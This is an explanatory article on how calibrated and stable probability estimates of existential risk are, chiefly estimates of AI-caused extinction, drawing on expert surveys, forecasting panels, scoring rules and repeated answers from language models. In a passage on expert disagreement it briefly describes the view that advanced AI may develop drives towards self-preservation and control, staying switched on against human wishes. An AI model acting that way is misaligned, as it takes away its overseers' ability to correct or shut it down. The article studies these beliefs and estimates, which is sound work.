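# How calibrated and how stable are probability estimates of existential risk?

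## What these probabilities are and why they are hard to test

An estimate of existential risk is the probability someone assigns to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers, forecasters and philosophers have estimated this probability for nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and, most often in recent years, artificial intelligence. The AI estimate is nicknamed P(doom), for "probability of doom".

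Some probabilities of disaster come from counting past cases. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, give the annual risk of death in the United States as 1 in 3.5 million from terrorist attacks, based on figures for 1970 to 2007, and 1 in 8 million from floods. Human extinction has no past cases to count, so people give subjective probabilities instead. A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person expects an event, given what that person knows. Two people can hold different subjective probabilities for the same event without either having miscalculated.

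Researchers disagree about how much such a number is worth. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call estimates for AI "feelings dressed up as numbers". They accept that forecasters can in principle assign a probability to a unique event, but argue that doing so requires either similar past cases or a trustworthy theory. Asteroid risk meets this requirement because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. People have compared AI risk to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and mass-casualty accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

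The argument for stating a number anyway is that it is less ambiguous than words, since someone who says 10% has at least ruled out 60%. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments identified the "superforecasters" (people with exceptional accuracy on short-run questions), told a conference that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80% (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

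Readers can't tell what a probability estimate rules out unless it specifies an outcome and a deadline. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, gave both in September 2026. He wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Amodei's wording specifies neither a precise outcome nor a date, so the two figures are not comparable.

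### Calibration and scoring

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happen. Checking this takes many forecasts. In Tetlock's account, forecasting skill has two parts, calibration and resolution, which is the ability to give different probabilities to events that will happen and events that won't. If it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who says "10%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones.

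A scoring rule grades forecasts against what happened. The best known is the Brier score. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) uses a version that scores each yes-or-no question as 2 × (1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst possible.

| Forecast | Stated probability | Result | f | Brier score |
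|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | 80% | Rain | 0.8 | 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 |
| The train will be late | 30% | On time | 0.7 | 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 |
| The home team will win | 60% | No win | 0.4 | 2 × 0.6² = 0.72 |
| The parcel will come by Friday | 90% | It came | 0.9 | 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 |

The average is 0.25. Someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.50.

The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe. A forecaster who believes that rain has an 80% chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32. If she exaggerates to 100%, her expected score worsens to 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.40. Hedging down to 60% also gives 0.40.

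Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, is the natural logarithm of f. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast down to minus infinity. Karger and his co-authors prefer it for existential risk because it distinguishes better between small probabilities. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%. Their Brier scores are 1.96 and 2.00, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, and her other forecasts can't raise her average above that.

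### Error, instability, disagreement and uncertainty

Critics who call existential risk estimates unreliable may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

A person's probability estimates are poorly calibrated when events happen much more or less often than the estimates imply, for example when three in ten of the events they gave a 10% chance occur. An estimate is unstable if the person changes it without learning anything relevant, such as from 5% in March to 20% in April. Researchers measure stability by asking the same people the same question twice and computing the test-retest reliability, a statistic for how closely the two sets of answers agree. Estimates of very small probabilities seem especially prone to instability. Karger and colleagues cite the long-standing finding that people give too much weight to a near-zero chance when a question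 draws their attention to it, and otherwise underweight or ignore it. Stability alone is little evidence of accuracy, because a person can repeat "30%" for twenty years when the true probability is a thousand times smaller.

Disagreement between people is easily mistaken for doubt within each of them. In spring 2011 American intelligence officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser recount in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that the officials' estimates ran from 30 or 40% up to 95%, and that President Obama found the discussion confusing, even misleading. Yet each official could have been confident in their own estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser's later paper, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2017), gives part of the explanation for the spread. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team, who put the probability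 at 95%, belonged to a group that trusted its methods after recent successes. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60%; his work on Iraq's supposed weapons programmes had left him wary of circumstantial evidence.

Percentage points understate disagreements about small probabilities. Estimates of 1% and 0.1% differ by less than one percentage point, but a forecaster who gives 1% thinks the event is ten times as likely as one who gives 0.1%. For this reason, people often compare odds, p/(1 − p), or log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. In log-odds, 1% is −4.6 and 0.1% is −6.9. That gap is about the same as the gap between 10% and 1%, and much larger than the gap between 50% and 51%.

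Second-order uncertainty is a person's uncertainty about their own probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser define it as a belief about the chances that the right estimate, on the available evidence, is 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. People usually express it as a range. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expressed it when he told the BBC that a P(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", according to Harford (2026), *The problem with P(doom)*. Axios similarly reports that a 10% figure at AI laboratories can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Some theorists replace the single number with a set or range of probabilities, called an *imprecise probability*.

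### Why outcomes barely test the estimates

Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts, as Harford summarizes it, was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. This is hard to do for human extinction because it can happen at most once, many of the deadlines are decades away, and nobody would be left to score the forecast if it happened. A lesser existential catastrophe might leave survivors, but they presumably wouldn't be scoring forecasts either. The only outcome anyone can ever record is therefore survival, which most forecasters expected.

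Suppose one person puts the probability of extinction by 2100 at 1% and another puts it at 10%. If humanity survives to that date, the first person will have given the outcome a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.90. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on evidence, survival shifts the odds towards the first person's view by a factor of 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. An observer who began with even odds on the two views would then favour the first by 52% to 48%, after roughly three-quarters of a century. If both forecasters had spread their risk evenly over that time, each year without extinction would have shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.001. Extinction would have favoured the second forecaster by ten to one, but nobody would be left to observe it. It is also unclear whether survivors may treat their own survival as ordinary evidence, since they could not have observed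 anything else.

Telling a 1% risk from a 2% risk by counting outcomes takes on the order of a thousand comparable cases, and humanity has only one history. Suppose an event has the same chance of occurring in each of many independent cases, either 1% or 2%, and an investigator has to find out which. In a hundred cases she expects one occurrence at the lower rate and two at the higher. Seeing none would not settle the question, since that has a 37% chance at the lower rate and a 13% chance at the higher. In a thousand cases she expects ten or twenty, and if she draws the line at fifteen she will still pick the wrong rate about one time in ten.

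Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecaster's record on other questions can stand in for the missing cases. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. Forecaster F reports it exactly, but forecaster G never goes below 1%, so she reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each forecaster answers a different set of questions. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better average score, each forecaster must make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under the Brier rule. The numbers are so large because the two forecasters differ on only 1% of events, and only slightly on those, so random variation in the outcomes hides the difference in smaller samples.

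Those figures are so high in large part because F and G answer different sets of questions. If they answer the same ones, luck affects them equally wherever they agree, so it cancels out of the comparison. A similar calculation then requires closer to 100,000 forecasts, about a thousand of them for events rarer than 1%, which is far fewer but still unattainable for catastrophes. A forecaster can therefore still overstate rare risks by a large factor and keep an excellent record. Understating them is easier to detect, because a logarithmic score worsens greatly if even one event that the forecaster called nearly impossible happens.

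*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilistic forecasts make people accountable because anyone can track who predicts AI progress accurately. This is true of AI progress, but Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that the skill carries over to predicting extinction. They point out that a forecaster with a good record on elections would convince nobody by announcing that aliens will land within a year. Partial substitutes for a track record on extinction include short-run questions about smaller disasters and the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), which asks forecasters to predict one another's forecasts.

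Events will not soon provide feedback that could correct a forecaster who says 10% or one who says 1%, so people have to rely partly on their own doubts about the number instead. None of this shows that either estimate is too high.

### Three ways of being unsure

"I'm not sure of my 10%" is ambiguous. The speaker may mean that they would answer differently tomorrow, which is a doubt about the stability of their own judgement more than about the risk. Someone could read the same evidence and give 5% when tired and 15% when rested.

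Or the speaker may mean that they expect new evidence to change their estimate. A probability that would change little in response to relevant new evidence is called resilient. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this aspect of confidence "responsiveness to new information", and they stress that it depends on what people can find out in the time available. When officials first told Obama about the Abbottabad compound in autumn 2010, he asked for more intelligence. By the following spring, they had run out of ways to get it, and the risk that the occupants would leave was growing. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's reading, the prospect of learning more was the only major element of the uncertainty that had changed, and that change determined the timing of the raid.

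The remaining possibility is that *the evidence does not single out a number*. An analyst who gives a candidate a 50% chance may have a rigorous study showing a tied race, or may have no idea who is ahead. Friedman and Zeckhauser divide this kind of doubt into two parts. The first is how much a judgement rests on prior assumptions instead of evidence about the case. The second is how wide a range of opinion remains reasonable. That range can stay wide even when the evidence is good, as when rigorous climate models built on different data produce different results.

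Expecting to learn more is easy to confuse with lacking a well-supported probability, but either can occur without the other. If a fair coin is tossed and covered with a cup, the evidence supports a probability of exactly 50% for heads, even though lifting the cup will change it to 0 or 100%. The probability of a war between the United States and China by 2030, one of Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples, is the opposite case. Reasonable people disagree widely about it, yet further study is unlikely to change an analyst's estimate in time to matter.

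People can make such distinctions when someone spells them out. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security professionals short scenarios, among them a hostage rescue and a drone strike. They varied the stated probability and three kinds of confidence in it: the reliability of the evidence, the disagreement among analysts and the prospect of learning more. Each kind of confidence separately affected how the professionals judged the decision. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made their own political forecasts, and even novices could tell the three kinds apart. Neither experiment covered answers that drift from day to day.

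How a person should respond to the doubt depends on which kind it is. Someone whose answer changes from day to day can ask herself the question several times and average the answers. Someone who expects new evidence has a reason to look for it, or to wait for it if waiting does little harm. If everything she knows fits 1% as well as it fits 20%, neither approach helps much, and she has to decide whether to hold a single number at all.

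## Survey evidence on the spread and firmness of answers

The largest surveys about existential risk have asked AI researchers about AI. The research group AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the third round, from autumn 2023. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part.

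A random subset of the researchers was asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 1,321 answered. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reexamined the individual responses and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

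The lowest answers are hard to interpret. The middle 90% of answers begins at 0%, so at least one respondent in twenty gave zero or a number that rounds to it. Someone who really assigned zero would have to stay there whatever the evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies the existing odds, and any multiple of zero is zero. Most of these researchers probably meant that the risk was negligible, but an answer of 0% doesn't show whether they meant one in a thousand or one in a billion.

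AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the mean answer to the same question was 18.3% and the median 10%. Across three variants of the question, which drew 1,489 answers, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, with answers in the top quarter ranging up to 100%. The gap between the median and the upper quartile is larger in percentage points than the gap between the lower quartile and the median, but smaller in odds, since going from 10% to 25% triples the odds and going from 1% to 10% multiplies them by eleven.

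The doubling of the median may not reflect a large change of opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share of respondents answering 10% or more passes one half. That share was between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording, and 51% by the end of 2024, while the mean rose by only two percentage points.

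Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 did not reply, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject or more worried by it. According to Portfolio.hu, researchers at the leading AI companies are also probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey's methods are. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, since someone can give a catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

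The 2024 answers were also more than 18 months old when they appeared. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In December 2024, 34% had preferred slower progress to the current or a faster pace. The two surveys asked different questions, though, and these results measure preferences about the pace of development, not estimates of risk.

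### What the question leaves open

Some of the spread may come from people answering different questions. Two researchers who hold the same views can still give 5% and 40% if one has a shorter period in mind, counts only extinction, or assumes that governments will step in.

Grace and colleagues could check part of this, because they randomly gave each respondent one of three wordings.

| What AI causes extinction or disempowerment through, and when | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Width of the middle half |
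|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 points | 5% | 19 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 19.4% | 26 points | 10% | 29 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 22 points | 5% | 20 points |

Answers varied much more within each of the three groups than between them, and the wording respondents received accounts for less than 1% of the total variance. The 100-year deadline lowered the mean by less than two points, so either most respondents already expected any catastrophe to come within a century or they paid little attention to the deadline.

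The group that saw the loss-of-control wording gave a mean three points higher and a median twice as high as the group asked about AI advances in general, even though a catastrophe from human inability to control AI is one kind of catastrophe from AI advances and so can't be more probable. The smaller 2022 survey had shown the same pattern. Naming a mechanism perhaps makes the catastrophe easier to picture. The effect is modest compared with those found in experiments on question format.

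Deadlines and assumptions vary much more in public statements than in surveys. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several estimates made after Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. These numbers alone are not enough to tell whether Williams is more pessimistic than Irving.

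The AI Impacts question doesn't mention countermeasures either, and this can change the answers a great deal. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 40% if nobody intervenes and 5% if governments act effectively, and she gives effective action a 60% chance. Her overall probability is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 5% = 19%. But if she thinks the question assumes nobody intervenes, she answers 40%. A commenter on Hanania's essay pointed out that a low forecast may already include the expectation that governments will regulate, in which case it is no argument against regulating.

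In the 2026 study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over several rounds. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 assuming business as usual, but only five assuming that people took pragmatic precautions. The threshold for a catastrophe was far below extinction, which is why so many risks could pass 10% within five years. More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses would count.

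Forecasts also depend on how fast AI improves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts every month. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the organisers asked the panellists to estimate the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' median answers.

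| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In LEAP, assuming rapid rather than slow progress multiplies the median by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. In the December 2024 survey, the upper quartile was twenty-five times the lower one. If the researchers at the lower quartile had all been imagining slow progress and those at the upper quartile rapid progress, LEAP's fivefold gap would explain one factor of five and leave another unexplained. The comparison is rough because the two surveys asked different people about different outcomes. A researcher who expects rapid progress is disagreeing with her colleagues about what will happen, not misreading the question.

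The choice of outcome matters even more. In the same wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Such an event is clearly different from extinction, but the phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in the AI Impacts question is open to several readings. A researcher who expects people to hand over control to machines gradually and peacefully might count that as disempowerment, but it would not count in LEAP's question, which requires deaths.

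Panellists also disagreed about which catastrophes to call AI-related. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Some who attributed a larger share to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. If an engineered pandemic killed a billion people and its makers had used a chatbot, the two groups could agree on the facts but disagree about whether to count it as AI-related.

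### Disagreement that clearer wording would not remove

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for beliefs that might explain why experts' risk estimates differ. He asked 111 people with experience in machine learning, two-thirds of them academics, how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, but did not ask them for probabilities. The answers formed two clusters. Respondents in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a system that misbehaved, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Respondents in the other saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

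These disagreements are about how AI will behave, so a more precise question about extinction wouldn't resolve them. They also help to explain why estimates differ by such large factors. Someone who believes that an off switch will always work will rule out most of the probability they would otherwise give to losing control.

Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with research on AI safety. About 63% of his respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue similar subgoals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the term better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variance in that opinion. The influence may also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have a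 reason to read about its dangers. Most of the roughly ten safety researchers in the sample came from the AI safety fellowship programme in which Field did the study. Only about one in ten of the people he emailed replied.

Most of his respondents (77%) thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate them, so at least a fifth must have held both views. These views are compatible, since a person can think that 20% is far too high an estimate and still consider a 2% risk worth worrying about.

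### How firmly people hold their numbers

A survey that asks for one probability can't distinguish a researcher who is confident in her 5% from one who would accept anything between 0.1% and 30%. Grace and colleagues asked for a single number when they surveyed researchers about extinction. When they asked about the arrival of advanced AI, each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, from which they reconstructed a whole distribution.

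The survey did include a related question, which almost everyone answered. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. About 64% gave some probability to both extremes. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. These answers show that few researchers are certain how things will turn out, but they don't show how sure researchers are of their probabilities, since someone can be quite sure that the right probability is 50%.

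Comparing the two questions gives better evidence about firmness, because the same researchers answered both in one sitting, and a researcher with one firm probability in mind would have answered them consistently. When they divided 100% among outcomes, they gave extremely bad ones a mean of 9%. When they answered one of the three questions about extinction or disempowerment, the mean was between 14% and 19%, depending on the question. If anything, the 9% should have been the higher figure, since that question assumed very capable machines would exist and covered every extremely bad outcome. The median was 5% on both the outcomes question and the general extinction question, so the difference comes mostly from people with high estimates. Many of them presumably gave a large number when they considered extinction by itself and a smaller one when they had to leave room for other outcomes.

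Researchers may also not realise how unusual their views are. The survey asked 671 of them how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform humans at every task. Only 10% answered "a lot", although the researchers' dates varied widely. Nobody asked the equivalent question about extinction. If researchers similarly underestimate their disagreement about extinction, some would presumably hold their estimates less firmly after seeing everyone's answers.

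Field instead tested firmness by having respondents rate the nine statements, read a short text and then rate the statements again. Some read a warning by a leading AI researcher, and others read a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Concern about AI risk rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Researchers may hold settled worldviews, but they may also have remembered their answers from ten minutes earlier and wanted to be consistent. Only 87 of the 111 respondents reached the final part of the survey, and Field did not contact respondents again.

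### Asking the same people twice

A simple model separates what people think from the noise in how they answer. Suppose that every answer is the sum of two parts:

answer = settled view + momentary error

The settled view is the average of the answers a person would give if someone could ask her many times and wipe her memory in between. The momentary error is different each time, and may depend on her mood or on the example that happens to come to mind. If the errors are independent of the views and of one another, the variance of a group's answers is the variance of their settled views plus the variance of their errors. The test-retest reliability is the share that comes from the settled views:

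reliability = variance of settled views / (variance of settled views + variance of errors)

A reliability of 1 means that each person gives the same answer every time, and a reliability of 0 means that a person's first answer doesn't help predict their second.

The model also shows why it helps to ask repeatedly. If someone answers *k* times and takes the average, the variance of her error is divided by *k*, while her settled view stays the same. If a single answer has reliability *r*, the average of *k* answers has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.5, averaging two answers raises reliability to 0.67, and averaging five raises it to 0.83.

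No published study appears to have asked the same people twice for the probability of human extinction, a short time apart and with no debate or new information in between. This may be partly because such a study is hard to design. People who answer again within the hour remember what they said, which makes them look more reliable than they are. If researchers wait six months, people may look less reliable than they are because the news has given them good reasons to change their minds.

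Without a retest, the reliability of the answers is unknown, but the model can still show what different values would mean. The 1,321 answers in 2023 had a standard deviation of 23 points. If their reliability was 0.9, the momentary errors had a standard deviation of about 7 points, which is more than the median estimate. If it was only 0.5, half of the variance was noise, and the errors and the settled views each had a standard deviation of about 16 points. The researchers would still have disagreed a great deal. Their settled views could have been nearly the same only if the reliability was close to zero.

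These calculations use percentage points, so a change from 0.1% to 1% barely affects them. Low estimates could therefore be very unstable without lowering the reliability of the whole group by much. A proper retest would also have to report the result in log-odds and find a way to handle answers of zero.

Successive rounds of the AI Impacts survey can't show whether individuals' answers are stable, because they compare groups. From 2022 to 2023 the median answer to the general extinction question stayed at 5%, and the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%, but the averages of large groups can stay nearly the same even if individuals answer at random. A more informative result is that, between the same two rounds, the year by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. Researchers may have thought that an earlier arrival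 would not affect the danger. Or they may not base their extinction estimates on their other beliefs about AI, so the estimates stay the same when those beliefs change.

LEAP comes closest to a retest on humans. In summer 2025 its panellists estimated how much AI would matter by 2040, on a ten-level scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, "technology of the decade", electricity at level 8, "technology of the century", and agriculture at level 9. Each panellist spread 100% over the levels, giving each an average level. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both then and when the question was repeated nine months later. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 74% of the panellists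 moved by at most one level, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

One level is a large step on this scale. In the first round, the average superforecaster and the average member of the public were only a third of a level apart, so a panellist could move three times that distance and still belong to the stable 74%. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%, so at least 15% of the experts changed their minds about which level was most likely.

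The 11% whose answers fell by more than a level are harder to explain by the news, since the average rose. Some may have learned things the others didn't, or become disillusioned with the AI tools they used at work. Others may simply have answered differently on a different day. The published averages and shares aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The question was also about AI's importance, which people may find easier to judge than the chance of extinction.

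### Repeated answers from language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can answer the same question repeatedly with no access to their earlier answers and no news in between. Kauk used this in November 2026, when he put the general extinction question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, word for word, to 241 models from 33 developers. He asked for a probability, a 90% interval around it, the most likely cause and a short explanation. If the length of a model's reasoning before answering could be adjusted, he tried every setting. He ran each combination of model and setting five times.

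The median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, one fifth of that among the human researchers. Despite this agreement, a single run had a reliability of only 0.54. Averaging five runs removed most of the momentary error and raised the reliability to 0.85, which matches the formula for averages: 5 × 0.54 / (1 + 4 × 0.54) = 0.85.

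The reliability of 0.54 partly reflects how little the models differ from one another. Kauk's figures imply that the momentary error in a single run had a standard deviation of roughly 4 points, about the same as the spread of the models' long-run averages. If the human researchers had made errors of that size, their reliability would have been about 0.97, because they disagree with one another so much more. A high reliability in a future study of humans would therefore not show that each person's estimate is precise.

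With more reasoning, the models gave nearly the same best guess but a wider range around it. Compared with a medium amount of reasoning, the maximum setting multiplied the estimated odds by 1.07, a difference small enough to be chance, but raised the upper end of the interval by 2.7 points. Switching reasoning off lowered the upper end by 1.5 points and raised the lower end by half a point. Nobody has checked whether the same is true of people who think for longer about extinction.

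The models' agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right. Kauk thinks their answers are unlikely to be independent, since developers train models on overlapping text that includes published surveys of experts. About 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or something similar. Shared training data could also explain why estimates from models released from March 2026 onwards varied less than those from older models, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points against 5.5. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Price is a rough guide to capability, so more capable models may give higher estimates, but Kauk's data don't establish this.

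In terms of the model above, the answers contain a third part, an error that all the language models share because they learned from the same texts. Running each language model five times averages out much of the momentary error, and taking the median of 241 models evens out the peculiarities of individual systems. But no amount of averaging removes the shared error. If the published estimates are ten times too high and the models repeat them, the median will be about ten times too high as well.

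Human researchers have also read many of the same books, papers and surveys. With 1,321 answers, the sampling error of the 16.2% mean is only about 0.6 points, but the mean could still be wrong if most of the field makes the same mistake. Developers could at least check language models for such a mistake. Kauk suggests leaving published risk estimates out of a model's training data and seeing whether it still answers 10%.

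## Experiments on how the question is asked

The way a question is asked can lead a whole group to make the same mistake. The clearest evidence is a survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP. In 2022 the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters spent months forecasting and debating catastrophes. It also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates. Williams, who wrote up part of the tournament with the institute, says they were largely from the UK and the US.

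The graduates first answered in percentages, giving median probabilities of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians fell between those of the superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and the experts (6% and 3%). In an interview about the survey, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director recalled wondering at first whether it had learned anything by asking the experts, since random people on the internet gave much the same answers.

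The institute then asked the same group again in a different form. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer was now 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

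The first estimate of extinction, 5%, was 750,000 times the second, 1 in 15 million. For AI, the first estimate, 2%, was 600,000 times the second. In log-odds, the extinction estimate fell from −2.9 to −16.5. An increase of the same size would have taken it from 5% to 99.998%.

Nobody has validated either answer, and both look strange when taken literally. If the risk stayed constant at the level the first answer implies, humanity would last about 1,500 more years on average. At the level the second answer implies, it would last more than a billion years, which is longer than animals have existed. At least one of the two medians must miss the right estimate by a factor of more than 800, because even if that estimate lies midway between them on a logarithmic scale, at about 1 in 17,000, both miss it by that factor.

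The ratio between the two risk estimates changed much less than the estimates themselves. The median estimate for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. Medians of separate questions are a rough guide to what any individual thinks, but respondents may have had a fairly stable view of how AI compares with other dangers despite having almost no idea what probability to give either.

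### What the follow-up changed

The follow-up changed both the format of the answer and the examples that came before it. An experiment to separate their effects would need four groups, one for each combination, and the two surveys cover only two.

| Format of the answer | Without examples | With examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | – |
| 1 in X | – | 1 in 15 million |

Researchers could separate the effect of the format from the effect of the examples by testing two more groups. One group would see the rare examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning. The other would answer in the 1-in-X format after seeing only ordinary examples, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6). Respondents in the original experiment were also answering for a second time, so some may have reconsidered for reasons unrelated to the new format.

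Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a further round in which the institute removed the least likely examples from the list. Several respondents then gave the lowest probability left on it. They may have been badly calibrated, or they may have been trying to say that the risk was very low. In the second case, they were ranking extinction below everything else on the list, and whoever wrote the list determined the number they gave.

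People who answer in percentages may be doing something similar with a different scale. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. When asked on a *New York Times* podcast for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said, in Karger's paraphrase, that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk, and then gave about 15%.

The graduates' first answers, given as percentages, were close to those in a separate survey of 395 people in the United States. *Public opinion about existential risk* reports that survey's median estimates of extinction as 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. The last two are roughly consistent, since a constant risk of 5% a century adds up to 23% over five centuries. These respondents were also fairly confident in their answers. But a new format changed the graduates' answers by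 a factor of 750,000, so agreement between two surveys that asked for percentages is poor evidence that the percentages are right.

### Variants in the AI Impacts surveys

The three randomised wordings of AI Impacts' extinction question had a far smaller effect, with medians of either 5% or 10%. The wordings varied the subject of the question but all called for the same kind of answer, so they don't test the effect seen in the public survey.

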